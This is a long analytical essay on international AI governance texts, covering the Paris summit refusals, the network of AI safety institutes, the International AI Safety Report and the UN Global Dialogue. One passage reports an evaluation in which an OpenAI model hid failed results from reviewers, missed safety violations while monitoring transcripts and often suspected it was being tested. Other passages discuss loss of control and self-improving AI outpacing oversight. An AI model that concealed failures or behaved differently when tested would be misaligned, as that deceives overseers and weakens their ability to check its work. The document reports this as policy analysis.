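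BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives a figure of 60 countries, which matches the official list if the two unions count as countries. *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, in The Times, gives 61 countries, as does Climate Action, which adds the two unions to reach 63. None of the three lists supports 61. Perhaps a few governments signed late, but only 58 countries are named.

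That is more than twice the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, and it includes China, India, Brazil and South Africa. But six Bletchley signatories are not on the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several countries besides Britain and America "refused to sign", but a country may be missing from the list only because its government sent nobody with authority to sign. He also notes that the United States and Britain hosted most of the leading companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. The Paris statement therefore covered a much smaller share of frontier AI development than the Bletchley one.

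### Britain's explanation

Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, sent the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, in his place. On the second day, the government announced that it agreed with much of the declaration but would not sign. The BBC quotes it as saying that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Officials pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Feryal Clark (2025) said it had also signed one on AI's effects on the workforce. Britain therefore seems unlikely to have refused because it objected to environmental or labor commitments as such.

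Less polished explanations appeared the same day. *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) quoted the minister for AI as saying there were "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with". According to the Financial Times report *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, someone close to the British government suggested that the wording was "too restrictive". This does not fit easily with the official complaint that the statement was too vague. A government could find one passage too vague and another too restrictive, but it is hard to see which passage of the Paris statement would have restricted Britain.

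Later in February, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to suggest amendments. Lord Vallance (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the two official reasons and suggested no amendments. Clark went slightly further in March, writing that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security, but that the negotiators had not agreed on every part. In April, as Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025) records, Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted to remove, and Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details". In July a third minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), wrote to another peer and repeated the February explanation for the refusal almost word for word. In none of these answers did the ministers identify a sentence that Britain wanted added or removed.

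### What Washington objected to

The United States explained its refusal even less. Law Gazette reported that it declined to give reasons, so the only evidence of its motives is Vice President JD Vance's speech and several accounts from unnamed sources.

Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Much of the speech concerned European law. He complained that the EU's Digital Services Act made American companies police speech, and that its privacy rules imposed heavy legal costs on small firms. He said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Mintz's *Vice President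 Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) summarizes his four priorities as keeping American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and helping workers.

Vance did leave some room for safety and for rules. In an admiring column, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, Hodges (2025) quoted his assurance that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". The Financial Times also reported that he asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI technology rather than strangle it. But the only danger he named for governments to address together was the use of AI by hostile states.

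Accounts of what American officials disliked in the text differ in emphasis. An official from a signatory country who was present for the talks told the Financial Times that the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off. The Times reported that they had pushed to remove "inclusive", "sustainable" and the reference to international frameworks. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites another Times report, from the first day of the summit, that the United States wanted no mention of the environment, the United Nations or existential risk (the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future). The leaked draft can be used to check what became of these reported demands.

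| What American officials reportedly wanted out | Draft of January 30 | Final statement |
|---|---|---|
| "Inclusive" and "sustainable" AI | Present | Present |
| International frameworks and coordination | Present | Present |
| The environment | Present | Present |
| The United Nations | Present | Present |
| Existential risk | Absent | Absent |

France kept every item on the list that had been in the January draft and lost the American signature. Existential risk was not in that draft, so its absence from the final text does not prove that the Americans got what they wanted.

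This is also why the American refusal doesn't count as a demand for candor. If the Times report was right, the United States wanted the declaration to say less about the gravest danger. Even if the report was wrong, the other reported objections were to the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" and to mentions of the UN, and removing those would not have made the text any blunter about what AI might do.

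### How to read the refusals

Britain's case is harder, because its official reasons do sound like a complaint about a weak text. Bletchley had been a British project. Kyle had called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic", as Ó hÉigeartaigh notes, and had said that week that mandatory testing of AI models would go ahead. Days later the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which at least fits its stated interest in national security. Clark's written answer is fairly accurate if British negotiators asked for a paragraph on cyberattacks or biological weapons and France refused.

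But the same answer fits nearly any failed request, including one to cut something. "Balancing opportunity with security" could mean adding a warning or softening a passage that might put off investors. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. If Britain or the United States had wanted its refusal to count as a call for plainer language, it could have published that language, but neither did. Vance set out a program for American policy, and Britain pointed to its other agreements and its safety institute.

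Many observers thought that London was following Washington. The Times wrote that Downing Street "appears to have sided" with the Americans. Starmer's office denied it, saying "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". The timing supports the suspicion but doesn't prove it. When Transformer published the January draft, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's institute, already expected that signing a similar text would not be in the Trump administration's interests, and argued that in that case Britain should "strongly consider also declining". The two countries were about to discuss trade under the threat of American tariffs. UKAI, a trade body for the British AI industry, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open opportunities to work with American partners.

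Both explanations can be true. If British officials thought the statement was weak, they had little reason to annoy Washington by signing it. A text that committed them to a strict testing regime, or one that Britain had drafted itself, would have been harder to abandon. On the evidence, Britain probably found the text weak on security and probably also saw some advantage in not standing apart from the United States. Ministers' public statements don't show how much each reason mattered.

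Hostility to AI governance in general does not explain Britain's refusal well. Its ministers still planned AI legislation, which Twycross described as part of "a broader global approach to AI security", and they had signed the narrower agreements in Paris. Such hostility explains the American refusal better, but not fully. Vance mainly criticized European rules for American companies and the idea that other governments might set the terms on which those companies work. The Paris statement set no such rules or terms, though it did treat international frameworks and coordination as good in themselves. American officials may have objected to the statement's general direction more than to any particular duty, since it contained hardly any.

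### Critics of the refusal and critics of the text

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, criticised the government for not signing the declaration. Andrew Dudfield, its head of AI, wrote in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that Britain risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe AI. His main worry was misinformation, the risk that the Paris signatories had named, so from his point of view Britain had turned down a text that contained something useful.

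Researchers and campaigners who worried about catastrophic risk were angrier with the text than with those who refused it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called its silence on such risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI found the draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, urged governments not to sign, Caroli reports. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Britain would have had allies if it had openly refused for the reasons these critics gave.

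Macron defended rules in general, telling the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward". Speaking after Vance, he agreed that governments should trim red tape, but argued that without regulation people would not trust AI and would end up rejecting it. He was answering the Americans, not the critics who asked why the statement had left out catastrophic risk. On that question, the French side was closer to Bouverot's view that the risk was speculative.

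Others made a better case for the French approach. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, writing in *Expert Comment* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, welcomed the shift from existential threats to concerns that many countries shared. According to an article published by eTrade for all, the organizers deliberately lowered their ambitions, even calling the text a "statement" rather than a "declaration", but the result was still "a leap forward" because the summit turned to immediate problems. France had taken up much of what the critics of Bletchley had asked for. The text covered jobs and energy, and India and several African governments helped found its main project.

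The defense would be stronger if the signatories had been blunt about these nearer harms. They wrote about AI and work without mentioning that people might lose their jobs, and about AI and energy without mentioning how much electricity or water data centers use. For both subjects they turned to observatories. The wider agenda had added subjects to the text without making it plainer about any of them. Claire Fernandez of EDRi, a European digital rights group, told Hersey that the summit had "completely ignored" the harms of AI to people and the environment. That is too harsh, given the observatories, but her group, which has little interest in existential risk, was as disappointed as the groups that cared about little else.

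Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits, so that governments could concentrate on existing work at the UN and elsewhere. Ó hÉigeartaigh also doubted the series could be repaired. He advised against using the next summit, in India, to bring extreme risks back alongside investment, inclusion and present-day harms, because he expected a confused agenda and watered-down results. He wanted a separate channel for security risks, with technical experts at its center and a focus on the most advanced models. He thought even Vance's government might accept this, since it would not require society-wide regulation. He suggested starting with joint testing by the British and American institutes and later bringing in allies through the institutes' existing network.

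## The network of AI safety institutes: agreement among testers

The network that Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to build on joins AI safety institutes and similar government offices, and was less than three months old when the Paris summit opened. Britain founded one of the first institutes in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments could not make effective policy until they understood the technology better. It expressed the hope that the institute's evidence would "lay the foundations for technically grounded international governance". Diplomats might have less to argue about if testers in several countries could first agree on what a model can do.

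Britain's AI Security Institute, which took that name in 2025, spends much of its time testing models before companies release them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. The institute lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, criminal misuse and autonomous systems among its subjects.

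### Ten members and no China

The network's founding document is the Seoul Statement of Intent, the annex to the leaders' declaration of May 2024. Germany and Italy endorsed it but have only a share in the EU's seat. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that the American secretaries of commerce and state confirmed in September that Kenya, which had not joined the Seoul text, would be the last member for the time being. The other nine are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership was the same in mid-2026, and it covers 35 countries if the EU's seat counts for all of its states.

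China signed the Bletchley Declaration but has never belonged to the network. It was outside from the start because it did not take part in the leaders' text from which the network grew. Before the first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treated China's inclusion as an open question and discussed a network with tiers. The founding members neither admitted China nor created tiers. In their *Mission Statement* (2024), they promised to engage countries "in all regions of the world" but set no procedure for admitting one.

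The practical argument for leaving China out is that testers who share methods for probing a model's knowledge of weapons or hacking need to trust each other, and the US and Chinese governments do not. But without China, any joint finding by the network lacks the agreement of the second-largest AI power, whose companies build some of the models in question.

The mission statement contains no voting rule either. In a fact sheet on the launch, NIST, the American standards agency, said that the United States would be the first chair and that members would discuss governance at their November 2024 meeting in San Francisco. In practice, one or two members prepare a text and the rest endorse it. The European Commission reported, for example, that its AI Office had worked with Britain to coordinate the drafting of the network's statement on risk assessment. All ten members had agreed to the mission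 statement before the San Francisco meeting began, and later texts list "consensus areas".

The network's mission statement looks like the product of consensus drafting. It sets out four areas of work (research, testing, guidance and inclusion), and the members qualified each one with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The people involved also partly overlapped with those who negotiate other consensus texts, since the US State Department co-hosted the launch.

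### Six adjectives for a risk assessment

The new International Network of AI Safety Institutes came closest to a common position on the dangers of AI in its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). Its members agreed that a good risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible.

Some of these terms have substance. "Actionable" means that an assessment should inform decisions, for example by comparing a model's estimated risk with a tolerance level set in advance. "Iterative" means assessing a model during development and before release, then monitoring it afterwards. "Reproducible" means that an outside evaluator could repeat the work and check the result. A company that tested its model only once, in private and after release, would fail to meet several of these criteria.

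But the members did not name any catastrophe that an assessor should look for, not even biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The statement suggests using tolerance levels and thresholds but proposes none, and it lets individual members "retain flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt any risk assessments". Their own ministers had written more plainly about danger six months earlier, when all ten members joined the Seoul ministerial statement, which has passages on weapons and on AI that evades human oversight.

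The members may have thought a list of risks unnecessary, since a document on how to assess risk in general doesn't need one and they cited the Bletchley and Seoul texts as their starting point. Still, the rest of the launch followed the same pattern. The largest announcement was more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated images, audio and text, where the main worries were sexual abuse material, fraud and impersonation. The same American fact sheet announced a taskforce to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber dangers, but the taskforce consisted entirely of US government agencies.

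### What the joint tests measured

Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint test, which they completed before the San Francisco meeting. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucination, in which a model invents facts although its task is to work from a supplied text. None of these is a dangerous capability. The exercise was a pilot to find out what happens when several governments test the same model.

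NIST reported that small differences in method and in how testers had optimized the model could affect the results. Suppose two institutes give a model the same hundred questions on virology, and the one that writes better prompts records 70 correct answers while the other records 50. If the agreed threshold for concern is 60, the two governments will disagree about whether the model is dangerous, even though neither institute has miscalculated or acted in bad faith.

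A later exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The only member missing was the United States, which had been the network's first chair. The Australian page, first published on the day the Paris summit opened, does not explain the absence. The exercise bore more directly on safety than the first one, because a model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply in another language. Members later agreed that evaluations should cover several languages and cultures for this reason.

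By July 2026, when its members met in Seoul, the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, had turned some of these lessons into a first guide for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026). To address the problem of the two institutes and their hundred questions, the guide recommends grading every model's answers by the same rules. Prompts are harder to standardize, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do. *Best Practice* warns that evaluators may underestimate a model if they neglect "capability elicitation", its term for drawing out a model's best performance. It also warns against benchmarks that the best models have already mastered, test questions that a model may have seen in training, and measuring only what a computer can easily mark.

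### Methods without findings

Shared measurements could help governments speak plainly. A foreign ministry can bargain over whether a text says "catastrophic" or "serious" more easily than over how many tasks a model completed. A minister who announces that a model has crossed a threshold is also in a much stronger position if nine other institutes would have obtained the same score. The ministers at Seoul wanted thresholds for severe risk, and ten institutes need a common way of measuring to apply the same threshold.

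The network's joint texts of 2026 do not go nearly that far. In February the network published eight areas of agreement, which appear in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Among other things, evaluators should know why they are running a test, explain their methods, estimate their uncertainty, and write headline findings that policymakers can follow. None of the eight contains the word "risk" or "harm".

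The first open question is whether evaluations should use "risk models", meaning theories of how the thing an evaluator measures could lead to harm in the real world. Some participants pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk, as when somebody runs a public benchmark. So after more than a year of work, the members had not agreed that a test of advanced AI should be tied to any particular danger.

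The July guide is narrower again. It covers automated tests of what a model can do, using existing benchmarks. Among the subjects it leaves out are:

- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- agentic evaluations, which measure how it performs when it uses tools and carries out long tasks;
- human uplift studies, which measure how much it helps a person to do something;
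- red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards.

These are largely the tests that bear on the dangers the Seoul ministers named. A government would want an uplift study to learn whether a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, and propensity and agentic tests to learn whether the model tends to evade oversight. The guide also excludes the interpretation of results, although shared approaches to "interpreting tests" were one of the network's four priorities in 2024.

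The drafters focused on automated tests because a new evaluator is likely to run these first, better guidance on some of the other types already exists, and the network may return to the other types later. Members promised in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) to give particular attention to agents next.

Secrecy is probably part of the explanation too. The same page summarizes an article by Canada's institute, which wanted as much openness as possible but would still withhold chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber test material because publishing it could help attackers. The British institute likewise says it cannot disclose all of its methods. If a test could show that a model is catastrophically dangerous, a government has good reason not to share it with nine others, let alone print it in a public guide. This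 limits what a network of testers can say together, even if every member wants to be candid. So far the members have agreed on how to check claims about AI models, but have left making those claims to individual institutes and governments.

### Three changes of name

While this work went on, the British and American institutes and the network itself dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's institute did so in February 2025, just after the Paris summit. In June the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex reported that change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*.

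The British institute changed less than its new name suggested. techUK (2025) described a stronger focus on security, including national security, but the research agenda that followed in May still had AI alignment and control as one of its three main areas. In a letter about the institute, Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote that risks might come from malicious users and also "from the models themselves", which is the idea behind loss of control.

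The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the network's change to "evolving priorities" and the speed of AI development, and announced that Britain would become the network's coordinator. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, talked about trust, and the announcement, which does not contain the word "risk", linked public trust to adoption and jobs.

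The new name arguably just describes the work better. The network had been running tests and comparing methods since its first month. The old name was also slightly inaccurate, since the EU takes part through its AI Office and France through a national institute for AI "evaluation and security". Members could still use the word "safety" at home. Singapore and Canada still have AI Safety Institutes, and in May 2026 Britain announced a closer partnership with Australia's. The network had not been outspoken under its old name either. Its mildest practices date from November 2024, when Joe Biden was president and the American institute chaired the network.

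That last point is the strongest evidence against blaming the Trump administration for the network's vague language. It doesn't rule out that explanation, though, because the network changed its stated purpose as well as its name. In 2024 the members described their institutes as bodies that help governments and society "understand the risks posed by advanced AI systems", and used the word "risks" seven times on one page. The 2026 guide opens with the need to "build trust and support confident adoption". If the members had wanted only a more accurate name, they could have kept the older sentence about risks.

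Nobody has published a record of the San Diego talks, so the cause can only be inferred. The sequence of events fits American pressure, and so does the absence of the United States from the multilingual test. The sequence would also fit a decision by the other members to choose a name the United States would accept. If that was the aim, it seems to have worked. In 2026 the American agency, NIST, posted the members' agreed points on its own site under the title *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Without the United States, the network would have lacked the country with the most frontier developers, and a neutral name is a fairly small concession to avoid that.

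Outside the network, Britain kept using the older vocabulary. On June 30, 2026, it issued a joint statement on "advanced AI safety and security" with Germany, one of the two Seoul signatories without a seat in the network. The AI Security Institute published the statement on its blog.

### One institute writes to its prime minister

On November 29, 2026, the British institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham's office published it the next day.

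In their most quoted line, the directors wrote that there are "no known methods" for making sure that a model always behaves as its makers want (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story, quoted their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". The directors saw no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

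AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The directors concluded that "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better ones without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". Faisal gives two of the figures behind this trend, both from the companies. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding equity. If AI systems take over more of this work, development could speed up while people's ability to monitor the systems weakens. The directors therefore believed that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain".

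Faisal also describes the institute's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When asked to review transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also see the written reasoning. It suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. These findings describe how a model tends to behave, a kind of evidence the network's guide had set aside four months earlier.

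| Text | Who stood behind it | What it contains about danger |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement on risk assessment, November 2024 | Ten members | "Potential and existing real-world harms", with no example of a catastrophe |
| Consensus areas, February 2026 | Ten members | No mention of risk in the agreed points |
| Best-practice guide, July 2026 | Ten members | Methods for capability tests; propensity, uplift and interpretation left out |
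| Letter to the prime minister, November 2026 | Two directors of one institute | "No known methods" for making models reliably do as intended; oversight may fall behind |

The comparison is unusually direct because the British institute, which coordinated the network in 2026, helped to produce both the guide and the letter. It is still imperfect, since a testing manual and a warning to a head of government serve different purposes, and AI had advanced between July and November. But the directors could have written much the same sentence about "no known methods" in any of the previous three years, and no joint text of the network contains anything like it. They needed no other government's consent for the letter, and they stated their conclusion in words a non-specialist would understand despite being "highly uncertain".

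The AI Security Institute (2026) letter did need the tolerance of the institute's own government, because the institute is part of a ministry. The letter appeared on the government's website on the day that Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee in support of a G20 agreement. The warning suited the prime minister, and it is unclear whether the public would have seen it under one who found it inconvenient. Its wording also doesn't commit the network's other nine members to anything.

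The institute also relies on the companies' goodwill because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it has no legal power to make them hand over models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might keep new models from the institute, and that Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month. The institute did get to examine GPT-6.2 Astra. But its warnings carry weight because they draw on tests of the newest systems, and the companies still decide whether it can examine those systems before their public release.

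## Texts issued in a chair's name: summit summaries, the International AI Safety Report and the UN dialogue

The two directors could write bluntly to Burnham because no other government had to approve their letter. The chair of an international meeting can have much the same freedom. The chair or the chair's staff draft a text and choose whether to consult anyone, such as the people who led each session or a panel nominated by governments. A participant who dislikes the draft can complain to the chair, publish a different account or keep its name off the text, but cannot veto it.

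The weight of the text depends on who the chair is and whether later drafters use it. The verbs also need careful reading. Participants can deny a chair's claim that they "agreed" to something, but "it was suggested" is true if even one person in the room suggested it.

### What Britain published as chair at Bletchley

The Bletchley summit's most outspoken document, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), came out on the same day as the declaration. In it, British officials summarized eight roundtable discussions after reviewing the points with the person who had led each one. For the roundtable on loss of control, led by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, they recorded that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that largely escaped human control. But they added that nobody could yet rule out that future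 frontier AI "could pose an existential threat", so governments might consider restricting, or even pausing, some frontier development. The declaration referred to the same subject only as "unintended issues of control".

The officials were just as blunt about more immediate harms. They recorded in their summary of the roundtable on AI and society that known frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The 2025 Paris statement deals mostly with such subjects but contains nothing nearly as strong.

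Britain published these summaries "as Chair of the Summit, not as a UK government policy document". Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, led the discussion of what developers should do. Its summary includes the point that company policies don't replace the need for governments to regulate, although Sunak had said a week earlier that Britain would not rush to regulate. The disclaimer let the government publish that point as chair without adopting it as policy.

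The Chair's Summary, which the UK government published a day later, covers the whole summit and lists "more ambitious policies". Under one, governments would presume a model dangerous until it was proved safe, and it would have to pass through "gates" before release. Under others, governments would test models early in training or put companies' voluntary commitments on a legal footing. AI used in critical infrastructure would need an "infallible off-switch".

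No government adopted any of this at Bletchley. Most of the ideas appear after phrases such as "it was suggested" or "there was a discussion", so readers can't tell whether the United States proposed the gates or a single professor did. Britain also acknowledged that its overview of the themes included some of its own priorities. According to the summary, participants agreed to return to the ambitious ideas in South Korea and France. The companies' promise at Seoul not to release a model above their risk thresholds resembles a gate, though each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models meet them, and the idea may have come from somewhere other than the summary.

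### The testing statement: more names, milder verbs

Britain issued a chair's statement for one session on November 2. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies or company divisions. China is not among them, although by one account its vice minister attended the leaders' meetings that day.

The participants said that governments and developers should work together to test new models for risks to national security, safety and society, both before and after release. The commitments are soft. Governments "recognise their increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models, subject to local law. They "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in testing, and to share results where that is safe. Developers accept a responsibility to test their models, but they don't promise to give one to a government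 before release. The companies that had still not given Britain's institute access by the following April had therefore not broken any promise in this statement.

British officials described the same deal in firmer terms when they wrote alone. In the Chair's Summary, they wrote that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the coming models before release. In a press release, the UK government presented the statement as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging whether their models were safe.

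The version that lists the other participants is the mildest of the three. Britain seems to have softened its wording to keep their support, which a chair has good reason to do when using other people's names. Only an earlier draft could confirm this, and the summary and press release may instead have been loose descriptions of a carefully worded text.

The testing statement, issued by the British chair in November 2023, clearly influenced later texts. The Seoul Statement of Intent, which founded the network of AI safety institutes, opens by acknowledging it, and the leaders who joined the Seoul text represented the same ten countries and the EU. China's absence from the network therefore goes back at least to the list in the testing statement. Nobody seems to have taken up the suggestion of a pause, which Britain published the day before the testing statement without attributing it to anyone.

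### A report that governments support without approving

Britain used another chair's statement to start the International AI Safety Report. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023) records that the countries at Bletchley had agreed to support an independent review of the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. It lists the EU and 29 countries, including the United States and China. Mexico is the only one of the 29 that had not signed the declaration. They all agreed to a procedure and a chair before any of the review was written, so they had no wording to object to.

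The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report and provided its secretariat. Bengio works with a large group of academics and other specialists, while governments nominate people to an advisory panel. Australia's representative for the second edition was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*. The advisers can comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers make the final decisions on the content.

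Sunak told the Bletchley summit that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired the idea. Unlike the AI report, that panel's summaries for policymakers need line-by-line approval from governments, so a government that dislikes a sentence can hold up the summary until the scientists find wording it will accept.

The founding statement also limited the writers to summarizing existing research and barred them from recommending policies or regulations. They can therefore be very direct about what might go wrong, but they can't say which government or company should prevent it.

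The 2025 International AI Safety Report described loss of control as hypothetical futures in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It reported broad agreement that the systems of the time could not bring this about, but experts disagreed about the next several years. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it severe enough to deserve attention. A diplomat faced with the same range of opinion would probably have looked for a word that everyone could accept, such as "challenges." Because the report set out the disagreement, policymakers could see that some experts expected a catastrophe.

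The second edition, published on February 3, 2026, again reported that experts disagreed about the likelihood of losing control of AI. It still concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause this, but found that those abilities were improving and that models were more often able to tell a test from real use. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarizes a session later that month at which Bengio explained what had changed since the first edition. He pointed to AI agents that run for long periods, use the internet and people's login credentials, and interact with one another, all of which leaves less room for human oversight. Teo, who had led the Bletchley discussion of the subject, was on the same panel.

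### The American withdrawal

The United States supported the first edition of the International AI Safety Report but not the second, as Bengio confirmed when the second came out. Britain, China and the EU continued to back the report. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organizations, and the report has more than 100 expert authors.

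It is unclear whether American officials declined to support the International AI Safety Report because they objected to something in it or because they were withdrawing from international work on AI more generally. The report still appeared on schedule and discussed loss of control as openly as before. Under a consensus rule, the writers might have had to choose between American support and some of their findings.

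Still, the United States, which had the most frontier developers, now had no official connection to the main international report on what frontier AI might do. Its officials could treat the report as other people's opinion. Governments that were still named in it could do almost the same, since nominating an adviser doesn't commit a government to any finding. France had supported the project from the start, yet the statement from the Paris summit, which France led less than two weeks after the first edition was published, does not mention the report.

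### The UN dialogue and its co-chairs

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a far wider membership. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, calls it the first universal forum of its kind with a General Assembly mandate. The Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, in the same resolution that established a scientific panel on AI. It is meant for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share what they have learned, and its mandate does not include negotiating rules. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) described both bodies as "deliberately cautious", designed to survive the rivalry between countries developing AI.

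The first Dialogue met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. EJIL: Talk! reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. On either count, about six times as many countries took part as at Bletchley.

The president of the General Assembly had appointed two ambassadors, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, as co-chairs. They held six months of consultations before the meeting, and sessions in Geneva produced points for them to consider. On September 8, they published an 18-page summary. Its main findings are four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out. These areas closely match the four themes the United Nations had proposed for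 the discussion.

| Proposed theme | Corresponding area of "emerging convergence" |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | AI holds promise for development if opportunities are weighed against risks |
| Bridging AI divides | Gaps in computing power, data and skills call for investment and cooperation |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI; compatibility of governance approaches | Countries and others need to cooperate on "inclusive and interoperable approaches" |
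| Human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight | Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the AI life cycle |

In the third row of the table, the theme covered both safety and the compatibility of different countries' rules, but the areas of convergence include only compatibility. Human oversight, part of the theme in the fourth row, is also missing from the areas of convergence. None of the four areas mentions frontier AI, weapons, loss of control or catastrophic harm. The word "risks" appears once, without examples, and children are the only people the co-chairs single out for protection from AI-related harms.

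Severe risk had come up. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (Kawamori, 2026), a preview for the UN's news service, presented the danger of catastrophic harm as central to the meeting. In Geneva, Secretary-General António Guterres named safety as the first of four priorities and called for common baselines for frontier systems, according to the United Nations. Tammsaar himself had spoken of "safety by design and meaningful human oversight", IT-Online reported. Civil society groups wanted the summary to include prohibitions, among them one on AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

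### Why the UN co-chairs were milder

The UN co-chairs' wording was mild partly because they set out to report convergence. A veto can't explain it, since they did not need anyone's approval for each sentence. But a chair who includes only what nearly everybody shares is still subject to Underdal's law, because the least enthusiastic participants set the limit even without the formal power to do so. Britain had collected points of discussion at Bletchley, including some that few governments would have signed, and Bengio's writers described disagreements. The UN co-chairs could have reported, for instance, that many delegations feared a loss of control and others did not.

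In the delegations' statements, EJIL: Talk! found one recurring theme that suited the UN and might lead to commitments: universal access to AI technology and the capacity to govern it. Delegations said very little about which forum should keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. A summary that leads with development and the gaps between countries may therefore be a fair account of what most governments wanted to discuss. That is a reasonable priority for a country with little computing power and few trained specialists. If a chair had replaced it with loss of control, the summary would have been a candid statement of the chair's own fears rather than those governments' priorities.

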